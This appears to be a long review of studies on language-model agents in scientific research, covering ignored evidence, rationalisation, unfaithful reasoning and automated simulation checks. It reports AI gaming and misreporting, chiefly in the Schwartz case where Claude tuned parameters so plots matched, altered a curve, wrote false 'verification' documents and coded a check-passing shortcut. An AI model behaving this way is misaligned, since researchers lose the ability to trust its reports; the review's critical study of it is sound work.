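In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied many more agents. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two simple harnesses, with more than 25,000 runs across eight kinds of task. The tasks included identifying molecules from spectra, working out hidden electrical circuits and running molecular dynamics simulations.

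Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned 626 written records into diagrams so that the reasoning in them could be studied. Each diagram marked the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements in a record, and the links between them. Evidence with no link to a later judgement or hypothesis counted as unused. The table shows the share of records in which each pattern appeared at least once.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
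|---|---|---|---|
| Collected evidence but did not use it | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never tested a hypothesis it had proposed | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

Overall, agents left some evidence unused in 68% of the records and revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26%. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* also reported these figures, along with a 53% rate of unsupported claims.

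The 68% is less serious than it sounds, because a single unused result is enough for a record to count, and an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and made the most tool calls, yet it had the highest rate. The annotating model was also told to omit any link it was unsure about, which makes evidence look unused more often. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they reviewed in a sample of 25 records, but they appear to have judged only the links that were present, so their review is a weaker check for missing links. The 26% is not a success rate, because some records probably contained no evidence against the agent's hypothesis.

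Agents may also revise their beliefs without recording it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never explicitly updated a belief. It did so when a protocol required it to tie each change of belief to evidence. Some of the difference between agents and careful scientists may therefore come from what the agents are told to record.

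The unresolved contradictions are closer to rationalisation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, whose signals show how many hydrogen atoms sit in each position. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One signal came from six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but only three in the experiment. The agent wrote that the molecule was therefore not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later it submitted the same isopropyl ester as its answer, saying that simulations are approximate.

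Approximation in the simulation cannot explain the mismatch, because the number six comes from counting hydrogen atoms in the proposed structure. Errors in simulated spectra are mainly in the positions of the signals. The agent also listed a signal with four peaks as evidence for its answer, but this signal was another reason to reject the structure. Four peaks indicate three neighbouring hydrogen atoms, while the hydrogen atom at the centre of an isopropyl group has six equivalent neighbours and normally gives seven peaks.

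Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in the agents' performance, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. They conclude that better harnesses cannot fix the agents' reasoning. Their data support this only for the two simple harnesses they compared, neither of which had a separate reviewer or required physical checks.

### Four possible causes

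*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models' false explanations to human confabulation. Patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give plausible but false reasons for what they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that healthy people also do this when they explain their preferences. The comparison describes the models' behaviour well but doesn't identify its cause. At least four causes are possible, and each leads to different predictions.

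| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the necessary knowledge | It still fails when somebody points out the decisive evidence, and improves when told the relevant facts |
| The model tends to please the user | It defends a result more often when the user seems to favour it |
| The written reasoning does not reflect how the answer arose | Something other than the stated reasons determines the answer, possibly before any reasoning appears |
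| Training rewarded finished work | It checks leniently and submits results despite contrary evidence, more so after such training |

More than one of these could be true at once.

### Is it a lack of knowledge?

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested several forms of this explanation. They simulated networks of 20 invented genes that together control three measurable traits. Each network had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it raised, lowered or blocked genes. Afterwards, it had to name the fault and then propose a change that would restore the normal traits.

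Agents repaired the networks far more often than they diagnosed them. On 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the traits every time but found the fault in only 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored the traits every time but found the fault in only 35%. A successful repair, like a good fit from a flawed simulator, was poor evidence that the agent understood the system.

The researchers could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which experiments would distinguish the true fault from its rivals. On networks with a rival that could be ruled out, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, an agent tested its suspected gene in three different ways and all three results fitted the true fault better, but 14 experiments later it still blamed the suspected gene.

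The researchers then gave seven models records of earlier sessions and varied how much help came with them.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, the two faults and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and the two faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

Models could find and interpret the decisive result if they knew what each fault predicted, but they struggled to work out the predictions themselves. Guessing between the two faults would be right about 50% of the time, so the weakest models gained almost nothing from the record. This fits the detector study, where agents had the right numbers but did not work out what their explanations implied for those numbers.

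The third test was difficult because the models had at most 1,024 tokens for each answer, too few to calculate three traits for each of about 22 experiments under two faults. They also did not know the network's connections. More room for reasoning might have helped, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 in the heated-plate experiments. The models therefore seem to have failed more because they did not carry out a calculation needed for a sound comparison than because they lacked facts.

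Gogleva and colleagues also gave the models results that could not distinguish the two faults, because the predictions differed by less than the measurement noise. The models recognised this only 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise usually picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the results. Gemini's explanation of a chance reversal in the detector data may be a similar mistake.

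### When knowledge competes with the data

Knowing more can make the problem worse. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave newer agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, along with the data needed to answer them. They then edited the data to remove the evidence for the correct answer or to support a different one.

The Claude agents, which ran on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. When the data supported a different answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noted that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left".

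Zhang and Li combined these tests into a stricter measure. It counts a correct answer only if the agent also changed or qualified that answer when the evidence disappeared, and gave a different answer when the evidence supported a different one. By this measure, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 41%.

To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data well enough, but recognising the gene names had led many of them to keep the answer they already knew.

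Some of the agents' resistance could be reasonable, since a scientist might also distrust a dataset that contradicts established biology. But a scientist would be expected to mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer did not. Removing the evidence was a less fair test, because the agents had to choose an option and could often eliminate the others. When the agents running in Claude Code could also answer that the data were insufficient, they received less than half as much credit for unsupported answers.

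Something similar may have happened in the detector study. Electron showers are compact, a textbook fact that an agent can readily use to explain almost any difference that favours electrons. An agent that had never learned this fact would have had to look more closely at the photons. Eulig did not test this explanation by disguising the particles, so it remains a guess.

### Is it an attempt to please the user?

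Eulig's fourth prompt gives some evidence against the explanation that agents simply accept whatever the user seems to believe. All five Claude agents and both Gemini models rejected the false claim about early light. However, two of these seven agents defended the other measure the prompt suggested and repeated the explanation that came with it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, directly compared different kinds of pressure. They gave small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option and counted how often a model switched to it. In one kind of hint, they told the model that an expert favoured the option. In another, they made it look as if the model had already chosen it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer.

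The supposed earlier answer changed the models' choices more often than the expert's opinion did. This suggests that consistency with their own earlier output can influence models more than deference to an expert does, which fits the account of agents that misjudged videos after writing detailed plans for them. But the comparison was not entirely even, because asking a model to explain an answer invites it to defend that answer. The models also had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions are different from a long simulation project.

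### Does the written reasoning reflect how the answer arose?

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe on the models' hidden states from before any reasoning appeared. The probe predicted whether a model would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, did after reading the complete written reasoning. So in these cases the hidden states already contained information about whether the model would switch, but the reasoning that followed showed no sign of the hint's influence.

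Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measure this by asking a second model to read the reasoning and predict how the first would answer a changed question. For example, a question might include a note that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the first model chooses B only because of the note, faithful reasoning should let the second model predict that the first would answer differently without it.

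Models' stated reasoning is often unfaithful, but the measured rates vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases, and another in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and form of reasoning, so none of these rates can be applied directly to simulation.

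In Hase and Potts's experiments, larger models were not more faithful before training. Training models to write reasoning that supported accurate predictions raised the reader's score by 35 points on questions with hints, but by only 2 points on more general changes. The training aimed to make models disclose that they relied on a hint, not to stop them relying on it. A simulation agent trained this way might similarly admit that it chose an explanation because it was familiar, but still not choose a better one.

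Whether an explanation reflects the agent's reasoning is a separate question from whether its physics is correct. An agent may have chosen its measure because it believed that electron showers produce a sharp front, in which case its report was faithful but wrong about the physics. Eulig mostly interprets the reports this way but acknowledges that the study did not verify why the agents made their choices. The photon data refute the mechanism either way, so a reviewer can catch the error without knowing whether the report was faithful.

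### Did training reward finished work?

A model rewarded in training for completing tasks may learn to accept weak evidence of success. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes behaviour consistent with this. Its agents worked on open research problems with detailed instructions, substantial computing power, no time limit and up to five retries. Every submission was still incomplete or fell short of the standard set by the scientist who supplied the problem. Agents accepted results despite contradictory evidence, treated limited checks as proof that they had met broader requirements, and ran fewer experiments or made easier comparisons than the task required.

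These agents had plenty of time and computing power, so they did not stop for lack of either. But a model that judged its own work badly for some other reason would probably behave the same way. Comparing a model before and after training gives better evidence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that one research team found that rewarding only correct answers made written reasoning 10 to 14 percentage points less faithful, while accuracy stayed the same. Such a reward does not favour accurate explanations over merely plausible ones.

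In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for certain behaviour and later gave it instructions that conflicted with that behaviour. As training went on, the model increasingly wrote reasoning that justified the rewarded behaviour, although the training did not reward or penalise the reasoning itself. Ordinary reward training can therefore produce rationalisation. Neither this experiment nor the one on correct answers involved scientific simulations. Companies also rarely publish enough about their training to show how much it contributes to the behaviour of the agents that scientists use.

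## Reports from research projects that used language models

In the experiments on gene networks and heated plates, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Scientists who use a language model in their own research usually don't, so they have to notice its mistakes without a known answer to check against. Reports from several of these scientists can show that a failure happens in real work and what exposed it, but not how often it happens. People are more likely to write about a striking success or failure than about an uneventful project, and they can't report errors that haven't been found.

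### A particle physics paper in two weeks

The most detailed report is *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), in which Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He gave it only written instructions and never edited a file or pasted in his own calculations, although he allowed himself to paste in work by GPT and Gemini models. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

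The problem concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. It is 0 when the particles fly off in two opposite directions and 1 when they spread evenly in all directions. Physicists have measured very precisely how often each value occurs, and quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, should predict the same distribution. Nobody can solve the theory exactly, so physicists start with a rough answer and add a series of corrections, which normally get smaller. At C = 0.75, the largest value that a spray of only three particles can have, the distribution has a kink called the Sudakov shoulder. The corrections grow there, so the standard calculation gives meaningless results.

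The remedy is resummation, which means adding up the largest part of every correction at once. A simpler series shows why this helps:

1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … = e^(−x)

Stopping a series early can give a badly wrong answer even when each term is correct. At x = 10, the first three terms of the series for e^−x add up to 41, but the whole series adds up to about 0.00005. Schwartz wanted a resummed prediction for the Sudakov shoulder, which includes the largest terms from every order of the series, and a comparison with EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates electron–positron collisions.

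Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan, and Schwartz had the models merge the plans into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the stages in about two and a half hours, although it declared the first one finished after only 7 of its 14 tasks. It ran EVENT2 easily but struggled with factors of 2 and with sorting the simulated collisions into bins. After a few attempts, its theory agreed with the simulation. By the end of the third day it had written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots, and Schwartz found the serious problems only when he read it closely.

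### Plots that matched for the wrong reason

Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3 that seemed wrong, and Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". He investigated further and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch. The match was therefore not evidence that the calculation was right. The same was true of Castro and colleagues' fitted electrode, although in that case the researchers had asked for the fitting.

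A less obvious problem arose with a plot Schwartz had asked for. Its uncertainty band was supposed to cover three parts of the calculation: hard (the initial high-energy collision), jet (the narrow jets of particles that come out of it) and soft (the low-energy radiation around them). The standard method is to vary certain choices in each part and see how much the prediction changes. Claude left out the hard variations because it judged them too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

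The resulting plot looked excellent. By this time Claude no longer found any errors when Schwartz asked it to double-check its work. Schwartz remarks that the plot was too good, but he doesn't explain exactly how he could tell it was wrong.

In both cases Claude changed the result, which is closer to fabrication than to rationalisation. The "verification" documents are a clearer case of rationalisation. Schwartz had asked Claude to confirm that its resummed formulas gave the right first few terms when expanded, just as e^(−x) must give 1 − x + x²/2. Claude repeatedly produced documents that seemed to confirm this but contained coefficients that were not in the paper. In one document, Claude justified the coefficients by citing a standard consistency condition. When Schwartz objected, Claude conceded that this was "not a verification". Schwartz concluded that Claude had been writing plausible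 justifications for answers it had never derived.

Claude also wrote code that would pass a check whether or not the physics was right. It replaced a complicated formula with the product of the "singular" part of the prediction and a Sudakov factor. The result should equal the singular part when the Sudakov factor is 1. The product always meets this condition, but it left out physics that the paper's formula contained. Schwartz spent hours debugging before Claude acknowledged the shortcut.

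Claude's admissions are weak evidence of why it did these things. Most came after Schwartz had challenged it, and he found that under sustained pressure it would give whatever answer he seemed to want. He calls it eager to please, but that is only one possible explanation. The formulas and plots are better evidence, because Schwartz could compare them with a correct calculation.

### A wrong formula that looked natural

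Claude made its most serious error at the start of the calculation, where it copied a factorisation formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The whole paper depended on this formula, which splits the prediction into hard, jet and soft parts that physicists can calculate separately. The error survived into the revised draft. Some of the weaker models in TheoPhysEval made the same kind of mistake when they used five-dimensional formulas for a four-dimensional problem.

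The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't spot the error right away. He spent hours confirming that the treatment of the jets was the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences that this part was wrong and that it should derive a new one from first principles. Claude fixed the formula and recalculated what depended on it.

Another error in the soft part of the draft was the claim, made without a derivation, that soft radiation changes C in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz asked Claude to derive the change from scratch, Claude found that it depends on the square of the momentum perpendicular to the plane of the main particles, so halving that momentum cuts the change to a quarter.

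Claude also couldn't identify which checks to run, so Schwartz had to name the ones that are standard in the field. One was renormalisation group invariance. The hard, jet and soft parts each depend on an energy scale that the physicist chooses arbitrarily. The physical result doesn't depend on that choice, so the scale dependence must cancel when the parts are combined, up to the accuracy of the calculation. Another was the fixed-order limit, the expansion that Claude had earlier falsely claimed to have verified. Each check revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude needed only a brief instruction and about five minutes for each check. Schwartz estimates that a student who had not done them before might need two weeks for each.

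Schwartz then had Claude write out every calculation in detail and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. When all three agreed, the result was usually right, but Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. For example, none of them correctly applied MS-bar subtraction, a standard convention for removing infinities that appear at intermediate steps of such calculations. The convention also removes the constant ln(4π) that accompanies the infinities, and the models could not account for a leftover ln(4π). Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent calculations, because the models can share a misunderstanding.

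The paper went through more than 110 drafts and came out on 5 January 2026. According to Schwartz, its results are correct and include a new factorisation theorem. The final plot looks similar to the one Claude had faked, so appearance alone would have given readers little reason to trust one over the other. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a graduate student.

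Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the account as a guest post and had an interest in a story about faster research. The figure for time saved is also one person's guess. The reports of failures are more credible, because they reflect badly on Claude and Schwartz describes them in detail.

Opus 4.5 is now about a year old, and newer models may need less supervision. But the physicist John Sous, who took part in the Yale study that re-marked physics benchmarks, still sees some of the same problems. In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), he writes that in research projects the strongest models still drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established. This is his general impression rather than a documented case.

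### An error that a colleague noticed

Schwartz found the errors before he published, but the astrophysicist Paul Sutter learned of one during a talk. *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Sutter had used AI to help write a new version of his program for finding cosmic voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. The new version ran ten times faster and could handle surveys a hundred times larger. Sutter presented it to collaborators in February 2026, and about ten minutes in, one of them said that something seemed off.

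The program was handling the edges of the surveys wrongly. Sutter later described the error as subtle but "very wrong", and it had spoiled everything calculated from that point on. A survey covers only part of the sky, so the space beyond its edge has no recorded galaxies but isn't necessarily empty. A void finder that treated this space as empty would report voids that don't exist. It could do so while running fast and giving no error messages, but a map of the voids might reveal the problem if too many of them lay along the survey's boundary.

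### Five fits to one galaxy

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) had CMBAgent, an open-source system of agents for scientific work, analyse astronomical data without supervision. They report that it produced "physically impossible posteriors" and presented them as valid. A posterior is a probability distribution that shows which values of an unknown quantity are likely, given the data. This was a test rather than a real project, but it used real data and the kind of request an astronomer might make.

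The claim comes mainly from a task on the galaxy NGC 3198. How fast its gas and stars orbit depends on the mass inside their orbits, including dark matter from the galaxy's halo. The agent had to use these speeds to estimate the halo's mass and its concentration, which measures how strongly the mass is gathered towards the centre. Five runs on the same data gave masses from about 10 billion to about 8 trillion times that of the Sun. The published value is about 930 billion, and no run came close to it.

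Two runs gave a concentration below 2 and a very large mass. A third gave a concentration of about 30, the upper limit that the fit allowed. In one run, the model noted that its plot showed a long range of possible values, a sign that the data could not separate mass from concentration, but no run included a warning that its estimates were unreliable.

"Physically impossible" is probably too strong. A concentration below 2 would be strange for a galaxy like this one, but it would not break any physical law, and an estimate stuck at the edge of the allowed range mainly shows that the data did not determine the answer. The disagreement between the runs is better evidence of failure. Repeating the analysis would have been a simple way to catch it, because the answer changed by a factor of hundreds.

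Another of the reported failures is partly due to the prompt. The agent estimated the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, from the brightness of distant supernovae. Brightness alone cannot determine it. Halving the constant would double the distance to every supernova, but the supernovae would look the same if they gave off four times as much light. Rawat and Flek describe the constant as an unauthorised addition to the fit. However, the prompt they print specifies a fit with two free parameters, one of which is the Hubble constant. The agent did what they asked but failed to warn them about the problem. Its estimate of the other parameter, the amount of dark energy, agreed closely with the published value.

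The agent was no better at reporting problems in the other two tasks. In an analysis of planets around other stars, it put the boundary between Neptune-like and Jupiter-like planets at 203 Earth masses in one run, and near the published value of 127 in others. It did not mention in any run that its estimate might be unreliable. In a task on gravitational lensing, four of five runs failed to finish, and in the fifth the agent gave speeds for the stars about 5% higher than those observed, without comment.

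Rawat and Flek also set 14 shorter tasks that used CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the oldest light in the universe. In one task, most runs left out one setting, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000, even though the agent had access to CAMB's documentation. The agent used GPT-4o-mini for these tasks, so current models might well avoid this mistake.

### An audit that found 872 major errors

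A model can also make the opposite mistake and flag sound work as wrong. In November 2026 Casey Handmer announced an audit, carried out with Claude Opus 5.5, that listed 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The announcement mentioned 150,000 indexed papers and 50,000 audited ones. But Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that most of the 50,000 were only screened for things like copied text, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases, and that this screening found very little wrong. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, an average of 1.3 major errors per paper.

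Paul Torrey, an astronomer at the University of Virginia who works with the computer scientist Greg Durrett, looked at a few entries about papers he already knew. The first was about a 2015 paper that compared simulated galaxies with real ones. Larger galaxies tend to contain a higher share of heavy elements, and according to the paper, its simulations matched observations of how this pattern had changed over time. Astronomers estimate this share from a galaxy's light, using conversion formulas that can give different results. Claude objected that the match depended on using different formulas for different periods.

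Torrey thought the paper's claim was perhaps a little generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. He found Claude's proposed correction barely readable. It also relied too heavily on one conversion formula, although astronomers generally avoid depending on any single one. He had no obvious reason to defend the paper, since he had co-written one of the studies the audit listed as criticising its claim.

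Torrey also looked at the fourth entry, in which Claude objected that a 2018 paper's method for simulating supernovae did not conserve momentum exactly, although the paper claimed it did. A supernova pushes gas outwards in all directions, so the momentum it gives to the gas on one side should cancel the momentum on the other. As the hot gas expands, it keeps pushing on its surroundings and the outward momentum grows. The cells in a galaxy simulation are often too large to capture this stage, so programmers multiply the momentum that each neighbouring cell receives by a correction factor. Claude called this a "sub-grid boost" and argued that using a separate boost for each neighbour spoils the cancellation.

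To illustrate Claude's point, suppose two cells on opposite sides of the explosion receive momenta of +1 and −1. A boost that multiplies both by 5 gives +5 and −5, which still cancel. If the gas on one side is denser and its boost is only 4, the cells end up with +5 and −4, so the total momentum is +1 when it should be zero.

The objection describes a real way a simulation can go wrong, but that does not show that this paper contains the error. A reviewer would have to work out how the method sets the boosts for different neighbours and which step the claim of exact conservation refers to. Even if some momentum were left over, it might be too small to affect a simulated galaxy, in which case "major error" would be the wrong label. Claude could produce the objection in seconds, but judging it takes someone who knows the method. Durrett complains that people ended up spending time fixing the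 AI's errors in the audit, when the aim had been the reverse.

Handmer does not appear to have published a reply. Torrey's review can't be used to estimate how many of the 872 entries are wrong, because he chose papers he knew rather than a random sample. For a rough comparison, human experts in *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked 316 mistakes that a GPT-5 system had reported in published machine learning papers, and confirmed 83.2% of them. At that rate, about 150 of the 872 entries would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate for astrophysics could be much higher, because the GPT-5 system looked only for objective mistakes, while the first entry in Handmer's list is largely a matter of interpretation. Strong models' low false-alarm rates on medical physics calculations also came from problems with a definite answer.

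Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents are good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. But an expert needs to review the suspected errors before anyone counts them as errors.

### Projects that went well

Schwartz's project succeeded because he knew which checks to ask for. Other physicists have succeeded with problems whose answers are easier to check. Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* describes a project in which David Shih, a particle physicist, used Claude Code to develop a method for simplifying long equations. Shih compared the task to solving a Rubik's Cube. The method scrambles simple equations with mathematical operations and trains a network to reverse the steps.

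Claude wrote the code, ran the experiments, made the plots and helped write the paper. The finished method simplified nearly every equation in its tests. Claude made mistakes and sometimes repeated them, so Shih had to check its work carefully. The type of problem made checking easier, because a simplified equation must give the same numbers as the original for any input values. Simulations of new systems rarely have such a direct test.

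A result on gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, had even better checks. Anthropic (2026) describes the project, which used GPT-5.2, a model made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The physicists had worked out the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand. An amplitude gives the probability of a particular outcome when particles interact, and the expressions become very complicated as the number of gluons increases. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2, running in a harness, independently derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours.

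The formula then passed two further checks, the Berends–Giele recursion and the soft theorem. The recursion builds the amplitude for a given number of gluons from the amplitudes for fewer gluons, which provides a separate way to calculate it. Under the soft theorem, the amplitude must approach a known factor times the amplitude for the remaining gluons as the energy of one gluon approaches zero. Both checks come from established physics, not from the model that proposed the formula. They are also stricter than the comparison between Schwartz's theory and EVENT2, because an exact formula has no adjustable parameters that could hide a mismatch.

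A check can itself contain a mistake. *ASTRA* (2026) presents a system for analysing astronomical data with built-in tests of units, conservation laws and theoretical limits. In a study of filaments (long, thread-like structures in space), the benchmark for a filament in equilibrium was wrong. The built-in tests did not reveal the error, but an independent derivation did. If the researchers had trusted the benchmark, they could have rejected a correct result.

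## Trials of automatic checks on simulations

In Schwartz's project, Claude could run the standard checks within minutes, but only after Schwartz had named them. Several research groups have built such checks into software, so ordinary code decides whether a result passes. Unlike the hints that Weston and colleagues tried, these checks don't rely on a model following advice, but they need outside information, such as an equation or a physical law. They fail if that information is wrong or comes from the model under test.

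### A problem built around its answer

The method of manufactured solutions tests a solver on a problem whose exact answer the tester chose in advance. In the procedure described in *OpenSBLI* (2016), the tester picks a function, substitutes it into the governing equation and adds the remainder to the equation as a source term, so that the function solves the altered equation exactly. The function need not describe anything real, as *Mixed finite elements for convection-coupled phase-change in enthalpy form* (2019) points out, because its purpose is to reveal coding errors.

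Take a rod of length 1 with its ends held at 0. With a source term s, the intended equation is

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x² + s

Suppose the tester chooses u = e^(−t) sin(πx), a single hump of heat that fades with time. Its rate of change is −e^(−t) sin(πx), and its second derivative in x is −π² e^(−t) sin(πx). The source term must therefore be

s = ∂u/∂t − α ∂²u/∂x² = (απ² − 1) e^(−t) sin(πx)

The tester adds this to the code, starts the rod from sin(πx) and compares the output with the chosen function. The table shows the size of the error in the middle of the rod at t = 1 for α = 1, where the correct value is 0.368. The time steps are short enough to add almost no error.

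| Grid spacing | Correct code | Code that uses 1.1 for α |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.00339 | 0.0338 |
| 1/20 | 0.00084 | 0.0361 |
| 1/40 | 0.00021 | 0.0366 |
| Limit of a very fine grid | 0 | 0.0368 |

In the correct code, halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, as it should for a second-order scheme. *PDE-SHARP* (2025) gives the usual formula for the observed order, log(E₁/E₂) / log(h₁/h₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the errors at spacings h₁ and h₂. For this code, it gives 2.0.

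With the wrong coefficient, the error grows slightly as the grid gets finer and settles at about a tenth of the correct value. It is smaller on a coarse grid because heat spreads slightly too slowly there, which offsets part of the error.

Refining the grid alone would not have revealed this fault, because the faulty code converges properly to a wrong answer. Its answer changes by 0.0023 between the first two grids and by 0.0006 between the next two, so the changes also shrink by a factor of about four.

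The choice of function limits which errors the test can find. The function here is zero at both ends, so the test could not expose code that always sets the ends to 0, even when the user specifies 20. Passing the test also does not guarantee that later runs are correct, since a solver that passes with short time steps will still produce nonsense at r = 1. The test cannot reveal missing physics, such as heat loss to the air, because it only checks whether the code solves the intended equation.

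The source term also has to come from the intended equation. If an agent typed 1.1 into its code and then derived s from that code, it would get (1.1π² − 1) e^(−t) sin(πx), and the faulty program would pass with an order of 2.0. This is a practical risk because *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that generates its own manufactured solutions and source terms and runs the convergence studies.

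*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used manufactured solutions and grid refinement to audit a collection of solvers meant for training language models. *CodePDE* (2025) ran convergence tests on solvers that models had written. Only 8.6% of GPT-4o mini's solvers failed, but it had mostly chosen simple first-order methods, whose error only halves when the grid spacing is halved. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 wrote more higher-order solvers. A solver can therefore pass even if it converges slowly, as long as it converges at the rate expected of its method.

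Correct code can also fail a check. In the tests in *OpenSBLI*, a twelfth-order scheme did not converge at the expected rate, probably because its error was already as small as the computer's precision allowed.

### Testing finished runs against physical laws

AutoMOOSE, the system of six agents that Manna and colleagues built, checks the output of each run. Its sixth agent, the Skeptic, applies tests that the researchers coded in advance for each kind of physics. For growing copper grains, the main law is

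1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where N is the number of grains at time t, N₀ the number at the start and k a rate that depends on temperature. A plot of 1/N against time should therefore be a straight line with a positive slope, and the Skeptic rejects a run if the line's R² is below 0.90.

On 25 grain-growth tasks, AutoMOOSE wrote a valid input file every time. Of the resulting simulations, 19 ran to the end and 15 met all the benchmark's criteria. The Skeptic accepted exactly those 15, but its checks and the benchmark's both required an R² of at least 0.90 and a positive slope, so the two were bound to agree on most runs. Manna and colleagues nevertheless treat the Skeptic's results as independent confirmation.

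The four runs that finished but failed may well have been sound, since the paper reports that their grains grew correctly and the fit fell just short of the threshold. In a separate comparison, human-written simulations scored 0.750, 0.804 and 0.922 at three temperatures, so the rule would have rejected two of the three. At the lowest temperature only 2 of the 15 grains disappeared, so the plot of 1/N has just two steps and no straight line fits it well.

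The Skeptic's rule would reject AutoMOOSE's own run at that temperature, which scored 0.749. The agent that writes the summaries called this score "a reasonable correlation" and attributed the poor fit partly to the small number of grains. That explanation is probably right, but the agent had not tested it.

The paper reports no physical error in any of the 19 runs that finished, so the trial can't show how many silent failures the Skeptic would catch. Its laws for the iron–chromium alloy are stricter because they are exact. In the one simulation that Manna and colleagues report, total chromium drifted by 6.3 parts per million, against a limit of 10.

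Some serious errors would pass all the grain-growth tests. If the input file made the grain boundaries ten times too mobile, k would be ten times too large, but 1/N would still follow a straight line. The Skeptic also compares runs at different temperatures, using

k = k₀ e^(−Q/(k_B T))

where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and Q, the activation energy, sets how strongly the rate depends on temperature. The slope of ln k against 1/T gives Q. Multiplying every k by ten shifts this line upwards but leaves the slope alone, so the faulty simulation would pass here too. Wrong coefficients were also the most common violation that Song and colleagues found in models' first drafts.

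Comparing results across temperatures can still catch other mistakes, because the user enters Q at the start and the simulations should reproduce it. But the comparison needs a lot of data. With an input of 0.230 electronvolts, AutoMOOSE's 15-grain runs returned 0.296 and the human-written ones 0.267. A campaign of 1,000 simulations, extrapolated to large numbers of grains, returned 0.228.

In a later paper on the software, Manna and colleagues explain why they keep detection separate from repair. The repair program may shorten the time step, refine the mesh or extend the run, with at most three attempts per task, but it can't change the material's properties. The new run must then pass the Skeptic's tests from the beginning. These rules prevent the program from adjusting the physics until a plot looks right, which Claude did for Schwartz. Manna and colleagues describe the tests as grounds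 for rejecting a result, "not a proof of physical correctness".

### A checker that approved the wrong system

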